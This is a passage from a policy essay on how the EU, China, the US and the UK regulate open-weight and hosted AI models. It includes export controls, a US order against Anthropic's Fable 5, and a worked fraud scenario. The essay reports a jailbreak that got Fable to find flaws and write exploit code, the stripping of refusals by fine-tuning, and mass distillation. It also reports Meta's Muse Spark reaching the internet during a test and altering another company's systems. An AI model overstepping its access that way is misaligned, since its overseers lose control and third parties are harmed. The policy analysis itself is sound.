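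Released weights are a harder case. The same measure requires safeguards that suit the way the developer distributes the model and are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. As under SB 1047, the Lyon company could test whether its model is too weak to do serious harm even without its refusals, and release the weights if it is. Otherwise it may have to withhold them. The Code mentions initially withholding weights as one form of staged access.

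The Code requires developers to protect a model's weights from theft until they make the weights publicly available for download or securely delete them. Theft is no longer a concern after publication because anyone can download the weights.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For open weights, a recall could do little more than remove the model from the developer's download page and perhaps lead Hugging Face to remove copies.

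The duties on high-risk systems apply later. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. Mills reports that the resulting law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the deadline for most high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. The Act should take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament briefing. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU mainly gave itself more time. As a result, the EU can already penalise the developer of a model, but a bank that uses the model to score loans has another year before the main high-risk requirements apply, even though the bank has far more control over what its system does.

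### Italy's order against ChatGPT

In 2023, before the AI Act existed, Italy's data protection authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. According to Sun and colleagues, the authority found that OpenAI lacked a proper legal basis for collecting and processing the personal data it had used in training. OpenAI restored the service in Italy after giving users more information and ways to exercise their rights. The authority later fined OpenAI €15 million, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

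The complaint was largely about how OpenAI had trained the model, but the restriction applied to the service. OpenAI did not say publicly whether it had removed or isolated the personal data already used in training, so the weights may still have contained information about people after the suspension. Unlearning might not have removed that information permanently, but a filter could have stopped ChatGPT from printing particular names, which might have been adequate protection for a hosted model.

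OpenAI controlled both the model and the service, so the authority could deal with one company. If an Italian start-up had built the chatbot on weights downloaded from an American developer, the start-up could have added the notices and an objection form, but it could not have explained where the training text came from. The developer could have explained that and corrected its next model, but it would have had no control over the start-up's copy. Sun and colleagues would treat a dispute about training data as concerning the model, and a dispute about data that the service looks up while running as concerning the system. The authority would then know which company to approach, but this wouldn't remove anyone's data from the weights.

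### China's rules for public services

China's main rules on generative AI focus on services. The interim measures that took effect in August 2023 apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API. Providers are responsible for the content. When they discover illegal output, they must stop it, report it and correct the problem, for example by training the model further. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator.

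The measures exclude companies and universities that develop the technology without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory that only uploads weights is therefore treated very differently from a company that runs a chatbot on them. Howard wanted a similar approach in California, but he did not propose the political censorship that the Chinese rules include.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, describes the rules for generative AI services hosted in China as unusually well developed, especially on censorship and monitoring. He also says that Chinese models are released with some political discipline already in their weights. Qwen's answer about Taiwan may be an example. Inside China, anyone who offered the public a version trained to answer differently, such as Dolphin, would be responsible for its answers.

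Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to stop open releases. Running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and a dissident would still have to reach people through platforms that verify identities and monitor users. A criminal who uses a model to find software flaws doesn't need an audience, so controls on Chinese platforms are much less useful against hacking. Webster thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests could eventually change the government's position on open releases.

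### The AlienChat case

A Shanghai court had to decide whether a model or the application built on it was responsible for illegal content. Two developers had built AlienChat, a subscription chatbot, on another company's language model. Sun and colleagues report that the Xuhui District People's Court convicted both in September 2025 of producing obscene materials for profit, after finding that the app routinely generated sexually explicit text on a large scale.

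The defendants argued that the model could already write such text and that their app merely exposed this ability. The court treated their changes to the system prompt, their configuration of the safety constraints and the design of the conversations as evidence that they had deliberately steered the chatbot towards explicit exchanges.

Both sides could be right about the technology. The model had to be capable of writing explicit text, or no prompt would have produced it, but that capability does not explain why an app would produce it routinely. Running the same model on the same users' messages with an ordinary system prompt, and comparing the results, could help show whether the model or the app was responsible. The app's design would be the likely cause if explicit replies became rare, but the defendants would have a better argument if they stayed common.

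The developers' system prompt helped convict them, even though it was not part of the model under the component test and writing it would not have made them providers of a new model under the EU's one-third rule. A court that asks who caused an outcome can hold people responsible even if their changes involved no training. But the judgment concerned people who ran a paid service. It does not establish that a model's developer could never be responsible, and Chinese courts don't generally treat such rulings as binding precedent.

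### Exporting weights from China

China's service rules barely cover foreigners who download Chinese weights, so in 2026 the government began considering export controls. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from July, described meetings between the commerce ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. According to people familiar with the talks, officials discussed limits on overseas access to the most advanced models, both closed and open. In May, Chinese legal experts had suggested a tiered scheme in which basic open-source tools would need only a simple filing, more advanced ones would need a security review, and developers would have to keep the most sensitive models private or restrict them to domestic use.

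Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, suspected that the "golden age" of capable open-weight releases was ending. The draft that China's commerce and science ministries then published in October was much milder towards such releases. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports and invited comments until 15 November. Companies had to begin registering exports of the listed technologies immediately, before the list was final.

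Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft export restrictions would cover models with more than two trillion parameters. The draft would also ban exports of large models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", regardless of parameter count, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

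The treatment of a restricted model depends on how it reaches people abroad. A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) set out the main cases in a question-and-answer statement, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software | Outside the export rules |
| Lightweight version on a user's own device | Outside the export rules |
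| Installation on servers abroad | Needs a licence, which can be automatic in lower-risk cases such as the company's own overseas cloud |
| New open-source release | Needs a licence, which is automatic |
| Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the export rules |

China's export rules apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country. When a customer in Jakarta uses a Chinese model through an API, the weights can stay in China, so nothing has been exported. European law treats offering a model through an API as a way of placing it on the market. Each approach fits its purpose, since EU law addresses what a model can do to people in Europe and the export rules control who gets the technology.

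More oddly, publishing weights to the whole world can be easier than installing them for one foreign customer. MOFCOM says approval for the automatic licence should come more or less on filing, and once the weights are public, the rules no longer cover them. This makes sense only if the ministry has aims beyond keeping powerful models out of foreign hands. It says it also wants to encourage open-source AI, and filing before release would give it notice while it could still intervene.

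The draft is stricter about hacking. MOFCOM would ban companies from exporting technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to help find software flaws. These descriptions are easy to apply to a specialised hacking tool, but harder to apply to a general model such as GLM-5.3, which writes ordinary programs and can also build complete exploits. China could hardly continue to allow the release of its best open weights if the ban covered every model with that ability. But if it covered only purpose-built tools, anyone abroad could still download a general model and retrain it for hacking.

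So far the draft has not stopped releases. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open-source release and overseas licensing. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models. In November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), from People's Daily Online, describes it as the world's largest open-source model by number of parameters.

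## How United States federal rules treat weights and online access

China's draft export rules focus on technology that leaves the country and do not restrict online access. The United States wrote a similar rule in January 2025 and announced its repeal four months later. In June 2026, it instead used export law to cut off access to a hosted model whose weights had never left the developer's control.

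### Two withdrawn rules

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety on 30 October 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) distinguished the terms that California's drafters later conflated. It defined an "AI model" as a component of an information system, an "AI system" as any software, hardware or tool that uses AI, and a "model weight" as a number inside a model that helps determine its outputs.

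The main duties fell on developers of "dual-use foundation models". These were models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and many possible uses, that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or automating cyberattacks. A model also qualified if somebody could easily modify it to perform that well, and it qualified "even if" users received it with technical safeguards. Paul Scharre wrote in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), a commentary from the American defence think tank CNAS, that the drafters included the wording about modification because people can easily train a model's refusals away.

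The definition depended on the abilities in the weights, so a developer could not escape it by adding a filter or a refusal. This was a little strict for hosted models, whose customers can't remove the filters, but the duties were light. Until the Commerce Department set better criteria, developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. They had to describe their training plans, say who held the weights and how they protected them, and share the results of safety tests. Scharre pointed out that the order did not require approval before deployment, or settle what would happen if the government thought a company's safeguards inadequate. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records.

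The second rule was the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, published it on 15 January 2025, in the last days of Biden's term. The rule required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country, with exceptions for low-risk destinations and vetted companies. It required no licence for published weights and placed "no new restrictions" on access through apps and APIs.

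The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to control where model weights were stored, because a thief could copy them and send them anywhere at once. Foreign customers could still use the models over the internet. BIS did not control published weights, which it said was consistent with its general practice. This exemption was coherent as part of protecting an American lead, since there is no reason to guard weights that anyone can download. It was odd as protection against misuse, because a developer could need a licence to keep a dangerous model on a guarded server abroad but not to publish the same model.

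Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced its repeal, saying that it had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

### The Fable order

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and some federal officials began to favour safety measures they had previously resisted. On 2 June Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary government review of the most advanced models. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that an earlier version gave the government up to 90 days to examine a model before release, which the final order cut to 30. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order did not introduce formal licensing.

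A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted cyber defenders. On 12 June it received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter gave no details of the security concern behind the order. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody. According to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of to chips.

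The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic reports that the technique got Fable to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tested on writing the exploit code could do it, including its own older Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

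If those tests are right, the bypass added almost no risk, because an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. But the company was testing a complaint against its own product, and officials who had just heard of one bypass could not know on 12 June how much further it might go. The better criticism of the order is that it was too broad. Commerce could have asked for a repair, or for a temporary block on cybersecurity work, without taking the model away from people who used it for unrelated tasks such as writing letters.

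Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the old one did. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

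The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scale has four measures: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. Without an agreed scale, officials had no settled way to tell a minor bypass from one that justified a shutdown.

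Steptoe reports that Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had served in the Trump administration, called the order "simply cartoonish". Anthropic also objected to the order, but it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments and wanted a statute with a transparent and fair process. At about the same time, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 organisations that the White House had approved, and said this should not become the long-term default.

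Everything the government obtained in June depended on Anthropic holding the only usable copies. Neither the order nor the new classifier would have affected downloaded copies of an open-weight model. On 13 June, the day after the order, China's Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the release as a deliberate response to the order, marketed with a promise of access without borders. They argue that the order led foreign governments and businesses to see dependence on American AI as a risk, which makes open weights more attractive to them.

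### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company in confidence that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The Harvard Law Review essay examines whether the law supported it. Commerce cited a provision on military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter covered foreigners from every country and didn't specify which military-intelligence uses Fable made possible. Commerce also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology, but neither provision establishes that using a model is an export.

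A company exports technology when it sends it out of the country. It also makes a "deemed export" when it releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the rules treat as an export to that person's home country. If a German engineer at Anthropic's offices opens the file of weights, that is probably a release, because the weights and the architecture together are the whole working model. A German tourist in Chicago who asks Fable for a recipe receives a few hundred words of text and never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code.

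BIS's earlier statements suggest that the tourist has not received a release. In 2016 it said that a release has to reveal the technology, and that a brief look at an item, or just the ability to access it, may not reveal enough. It had also classified cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that treating a prompt and its answer as a release of the model is "a considerable stretch". If such an exchange isn't a release, Commerce had no authority over foreign users inside the United States.

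Commerce never had to defend its reading in court. According to the essay, it would probably have relied on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories copy its models this way. This argument has some merit, because enough answers can transfer part of an ability that the weights contain. In response, the essay compares models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. A determined engineer can work back from object code to source code, yet the rules on deemed exports expressly exclude object code. It would be odd to treat access to a model as a release because the model can be laboriously copied, when the rules don't treat access to a program that way.

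The distillation argument also fits the facts poorly. It would support limits on bulk use, but the order barred foreign customers from asking even one question. And the government acted because of a method for bypassing cyber safeguards, which has little to do with copying a model.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised another possibility, that some individual answers are themselves controlled technology. If a model's answer explains to a foreign user how to develop an item that the export rules cover, the model has released that information. Just Security, a law and policy journal, similarly argues that a foreign adversary may be able to get controlled information through an API without holding the weights. This theory is sounder than the one based on distillation because it identifies information that reaches the foreign user. But it would justify controls on particular answers,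 and an output filter could enforce many of those controls. The June letter required a licence for the two models as a whole and named no controlled item that their answers might help to develop.

Commerce could in principle have put the weights on its list of controlled items instead. The category that would have covered them came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the same administration had repealed, and even that rule did not restrict API access. Sanctions were another option. The Treasury already uses an emergency powers law to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but the Berman Amendment to that law stops the government from restricting "informational materials".

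### Publication and free speech

American export rules generally don't cover software that its owner has published. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that this gave Anthropic a plausible defence, because so many people could use Fable. The exception fits open-weight models much better, because anyone can obtain a full copy of them, whereas nobody outside Anthropic's control could obtain a copy of Fable. A company can therefore remove a model from most export controls by publishing its weights, even though this also makes the model available to the foreign armies that the controls are meant to stop.

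That result makes more sense because the exception, like the Berman Amendment, reflects the First Amendment's protection of free speech and access to information. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that Fable and its answers were informational materials. It also argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The company asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported.

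Legion dropped the suit once it regained access. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, reports the dismissal. The court therefore did not rule on whether access is an export or whether a model counts as speech.

The speech argument would be strongest if the government tried to stop a developer from publishing weights. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. Weights are a harder case because people can't read billions of numbers the way programmers read source code. Researchers study weights and publish what they find, but most people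 download them to run them. A judge could accept that weights are speech and still uphold a narrow restriction on a model that helps people build weapons, but a ban on publishing any large model would be much harder to defend.

### The review that leaves out open weights

The June executive order called for a framework for the voluntary review by 1 August. Hess (2026) reported on 5 August, in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, that the framework exempted open-weight models made by American companies and that the White House had no plans to publish it. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, understood the exemption to cover Chinese open-weight models too. He called the review voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses to cooperate has to fear an order like the one Anthropic received.

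Supporters of open models had spent July campaigning. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter of 24 July, compares open weights with the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed it. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, had warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. A company with a large legal department can handle a review more easily than a start-up can, and companies that sell only hosted models would gain from any delay to free alternatives.

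A more technical argument for the exemption is that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless, because reviewers would test the model with its refusals in place while criminals would use a copy without them. MacCarthy describes a researcher who asked a modified Chinese model for help starting a pandemic and got an answer.

Defenders also need models that will handle dangerous material. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with hosted models, but the safeguards hindered them because the analysis involved real attack code. According to Uren, they instead ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually have taken days. This is good evidence against banning open weights. It is weaker evidence against a 30-day review, which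 would not necessarily have kept the model from them.

MacCarthy agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but he thinks open models should face the same review as closed ones. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model. During a security test, an outside tester's mistake let it reach the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that it makes no sense for publishing the weights to excuse version 1.2 from the testing that version 1.1 would face.

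His answer to the argument about removable safeguards is less convincing. He says people can also strip safeguards from hosted models through fine-tuning or distillation, but this has the same flaw as Gomes's comparison, because the operator of a fine-tuning service keeps control of the modified model. A better answer is to test the weights with the refusals already removed, in keeping with the 2023 definition. Timing is another argument against the exemption, which leaves out the models that would benefit most from an early warning. Anthropic could repair Fable's safeguards after release, but a reviewer's finding about an open-weight model is most useful before the developer publishes the weights.

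A review can prevent harm only if somebody acts on a bad result, so MacCarthy would ban the dangerous models that fail. Critics reply that people share published weights around the world within minutes, and that only honest companies would obey. MacCarthy answers that most users get models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise thinks controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. A ban would make a forbidden model scarcer and harder to run, but it would do little about a foreign group that already has a copy and its own hardware, so MacCarthy also wants an agreement with China.

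### Chinese weights in American products

The July campaign began in response to Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came close to American hosted models at a much lower price. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations" were possible. Uren notes that not everyone accepted this explanation of the model's performance. Ball, by then at OpenAI, doubted that distillation could account for it.

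The Entity List mainly restricts what companies may send to a listed firm, so it is a reasonable way to keep American chips from Moonshot but a poor way to keep Moonshot's weights out of the United States. Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5.2, is on the list. Sanctions could go further by forbidding Americans to deal with a company, but a court might then have to decide whether free weights are informational materials under the Berman Amendment.

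Some officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic had not signed the industry letter, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called the company the most prominent holdout. Amodei replied in a statement that Anthropic had never advocated such a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good.

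Amodei argues that a ban on business use would mostly protect American AI companies from competition, because it would not stop the people he worries about. He worries most that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for war or repression. It could do that with a secret model, whether or not American businesses use its published ones. His second worry is that criminals will use capable models for cyber or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may carry a higher risk here, because nobody can monitor or withdraw them, but the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

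He proposed tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. He wrote that the testing would have to be global and include China to be effective. He also disputed the industry letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears the opposite in biology, where an attacker with a capable model might make a dangerous virus quickly while a defence would take years. Anthropic sells hosted models and would gain from some of these measures, particularly those against distillation, but its motives don't affect the point about who would obey a ban.

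Congress has so far looked mostly at the adoption of open models. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party went further in a joint report on 20 November (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Their committees had spent seven months examining why American companies use Chinese models, and took evidence from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used the models for work such as customer assistance and coding, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). They chose them because they were cheap, easy to customise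 and nearly as good as the best American ones.

The chairmen compare the models with telephone equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment after Congress warned about it in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove such equipment. The chairmen argue that models could be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. They recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative.

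The report combines two dangers that call for different remedies. One is that a Chinese model might have hidden behaviours that ordinary tests miss, or that American firms might come to depend on a supplier that later raises its prices. Limits on use address this directly, and they make most sense for a power company or a defence contractor. The other danger is hacking. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's latest model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. It also describes break-ins at several South Korean financial institutions. A rule for American contractors would not have stopped the attacker, who reportedly used a Chinese tool running on a DeepSeek model.

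Even the narrower rule would be difficult to enforce. A government contractor may buy software from a firm that fine-tuned somebody else's version of Qwen, and neither may know where the weights came from. A model's origin can become as hard to trace as its licence terms. One group of the chairmen's recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running", and an agency would have to do that first, because it can't remove a Chinese model from a product until somebody establishes that the product contains one.

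## What a bill controls when it names a model, a system, a host or a use

An agency tracing the origin of a product's weights may have to go back through several firms, each of which did something different with the model. A legislature that wants safer AI has to decide which of those firms should have duties, and for which acts. An invented case shows how much depends on that choice.

Firm A develops a language model, trains it to refuse to help with scams, and publishes the weights. Firm B finds the model also refuses many ordinary questions about money and medicines, so it spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning the refusals away and publishes the result. Firm C puts B's version on its website for anyone to download, and also runs it on its own servers for paying customers. One of those customers, firm D, sells an app that answers older people's questions about their bills and prescriptions.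 E, a fraudster, downloads B's version from C's website, runs it at home, and uses it to chat with hundreds of pensioners at once while posing as their bank.

### Five bills for one fraud

Legislators who hear about the fraud could respond with a bill about training, release, deployment, hosting or harmful use.

| Act that triggers the duty | Who has the duty | How they can comply | What escapes |
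|---|---|---|---|
| Training a large model | A | Test for dangerous abilities, filter the training text, guard the weights | B's cheap fine-tuning and everything after it |
| Releasing weights | A and B, and C for its download page | Test the weights with the refusals removed, then publish or withhold them | Models that companies only host, and E's use of a copy already released |
| Deploying a system for others | C for its paid service, and D | Filter requests, check accounts, review use, repair faults | A's and B's releases, and E's private copy |
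| Hosting models | C, and companies that rent out computers | Identify customers, remove files, suspend accounts | Copies that people run on their own machines |
| Harmful use | E | Not commit fraud | The acts of all four firms, and E too if the police can't find them |

The training bill applies while A can still decide what the model will learn, even if A never publishes the weights. It suits dangers that depend on rare knowledge, which A can leave out. Fraud doesn't depend on rare knowledge, and E and D both need a model that can chat politely about bank accounts.

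The release bill applies at the last point where A or B can still decide against release. Either firm can test the model with its refusals removed and keep the weights private if the results are alarming. After a lawful release, the bill has no further effect on the copies.

The deployment bill puts the duties on the firms that can do the most from day to day. D can test its app's answers about medicines and correct them overnight, and C can look for customers who run hundreds of near-identical conversations about bank transfers, but neither firm can see what E does at home.

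The harmful-use bill is the most precise, since it requires nothing of honest people. It also adds the least to existing law. Fraud is already a crime, so the bill could do little more than lengthen prison sentences, and the police would usually act only after the pensioners had lost their money.

### Howard's admission and the opposite cost

Howard wanted California to regulate deployment, but he acknowledged in June 2024 that a law covering only systems "would not stop a bad actor from intentionally causing harm". It would prevent accidents by people who were trying to do the right thing.

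He conceded slightly too much. Many criminals would rather pay for C's service than set up a computer to run a model, and a deployment law can require C to watch for them. The law fails against criminals who run their own copies, as E does. Accidents matter too, and D is the firm best able to stop its app from telling a user to take twice the right dose of a heart drug.

A bill that regulates release can also fail in the opposite direction. Suppose it required A to ensure that nobody could use the model, or any modified version, for fraud. A could not guarantee that after releasing the weights, so it could not lawfully release them. Howard called this "effectively banning large model release". B, C and D, as well as E, would have to go without a model or switch to one from abroad.

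A ban on publication may be right for some models. If A's model could guide a novice through making a pathogen once B had removed its refusals, A should not publish it. But a legislature that wants a ban should write one and say which models it covers. If it instead requires safeguards that developers cannot build, nobody has to defend the ban, and developers have to guess how strictly a court will read the requirement.

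Without a release rule, each developer decides alone. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for extra safety tests, while DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without comparable evaluations. They propose stricter conditions for more capable models. In high-stakes fields, developers might give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. Under such a rule, A could supply a hospital, but C could not list the file for download. This would preserve some benefits that a ban would lose, as long as every recipient kept the file secure.

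### How the wording moves a duty

Small changes in a bill's wording can move a duty from one firm to another. If a bill regulates "models", the duties fall most naturally on A and B, who make and publish weights. Regulating "systems" brings in C and D. It can also bring in E, because a model with a chat program attached is a system even when someone runs it at home, though E is unlikely to install the required filters. Regulating "services" leaves E out, since E doesn't offer the model to anyone else. The bill's definition also has to match the term it uses. California's SB 1047 got this wrong by defining a model as a system.

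The verb a bill uses matters as much as what it names. "Develop" covers A even if A never releases the model. "Make available" covers A, B and C's download page. Unless the bill limits the term to weights, it also covers C's paid service and D's app. California's SB 53 defines "deploy" to include handing over a model for others to modify and copy, though the word suggests running one. "Possess" is a severe word to use because it covers everyone with a copy, including E and a researcher who downloads B's version to study it.

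A bill also needs a rule for who is responsible when firm A publishes a model and firm B modifies it. Under a high computing threshold, like the one in SB 1047, A would remain responsible for B's version unless B used a large amount of computing to modify it. If any change passed responsibility to B, A could publish a dangerous model with flimsy refusals and escape responsibility once B modified it. Legislators could instead divide responsibility, holding A responsible for the modifications it should have expected when it published the model and B for the safeguards it knowingly removed.

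A shutdown duty makes sense only for copies that a firm controls, as Anthropic controlled every copy of Fable. A regulator that wanted to make B's version harder to get would achieve more by ordering C to act than by ordering either developer, because C can take down the download page and stop the paid service the same afternoon. A bill could therefore combine a shutdown duty with a duty on A and B to warn the hosts they know about when they discover a serious fault, though neither duty would affect E's copy.

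Finally, the bill has to set a standard. If it requires "reasonable safeguards", C can point to its filters and account reviews, but A might not learn whether publishing at all was reasonable until somebody sued.

If a bill makes release depend on a test result, A can find out beforehand whether it may publish the model. The bill might allow publication if independent testers removed the refusals and found that the model helped a novice with a listed task no more than existing tools did. Such a test makes sense for growing a pathogen, because testers can compare people who have the model with people who don't. It makes little sense for fraud, because every good language model would fail if the test measured only whether it could write a convincing message, and nearly every one would pass if the test measured improvement over models that are already free.

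### Hosts and cloud companies

Companies that give people access to models are often well placed to stop abuse because they can see how customers open accounts and pay, whether customers hide their location, and what patterns their requests follow. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) suggests that these companies may be the "least-cost avoiders", those who can prevent a harm most cheaply. Stout adds that many legal tools, including procurement bans and trade restrictions, work better on services and transactions than on a file anyone can download for free.

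Stout's main example is distillation, the copying of a model through its answers. Anthropic says three Chinese laboratories obtained more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This is good evidence that an operator can detect abuse that no regulator would see. But the accounts averaged nearly 700 exchanges each, so a great deal of abuse had got through by the time Anthropic published the figures. Stout's advice to police access and leave the model alone also doesn't cover E, who doesn't use anybody's service.

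A law about "hosts" has to define the word, because it could cover three different services. C stores model files for download. It can read a model's description, identify the uploader and remove the file, but it can't see what people do with the model after downloading it. C also runs the model as a paid service, where it can also check each request. A cloud company that rents out bare machines usually knows who the customer is and how many chips they are using, but not what they ask the model.

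A host required to remove models without refusals could find many of them by searching for the labels that Özcan and colleagues mention, "uncensored" and "abliterated". But B removed the refusals so that people could ask about their prescriptions, and the host can't tell from the file that E will use it for fraud. A duty to remove every such model would also take D's app off the market.

Duties on hosts would also do more to prevent crimes that need the largest models than to prevent E's fraud. Running those models takes expensive hardware, so a criminal who needs such a model to break into a bank's network may have to go through a company that can refuse. E only needs a model good enough to chat about bank transfers, which may run on a decent home computer. E can avoid C's fraud checks by renting a machine, and avoid a cloud company's identification check by buying one.

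### Britain's offence for abuse-image generators

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a thing "for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so the offence can cover model weights, a small adapter file or a website that runs them. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

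The offence was not yet in force in late August 2026. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April, but only some of its provisions took effect on 29 June, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guide for police forces by the law firm DWF. The official text still marked the offence as "prospective" in August.

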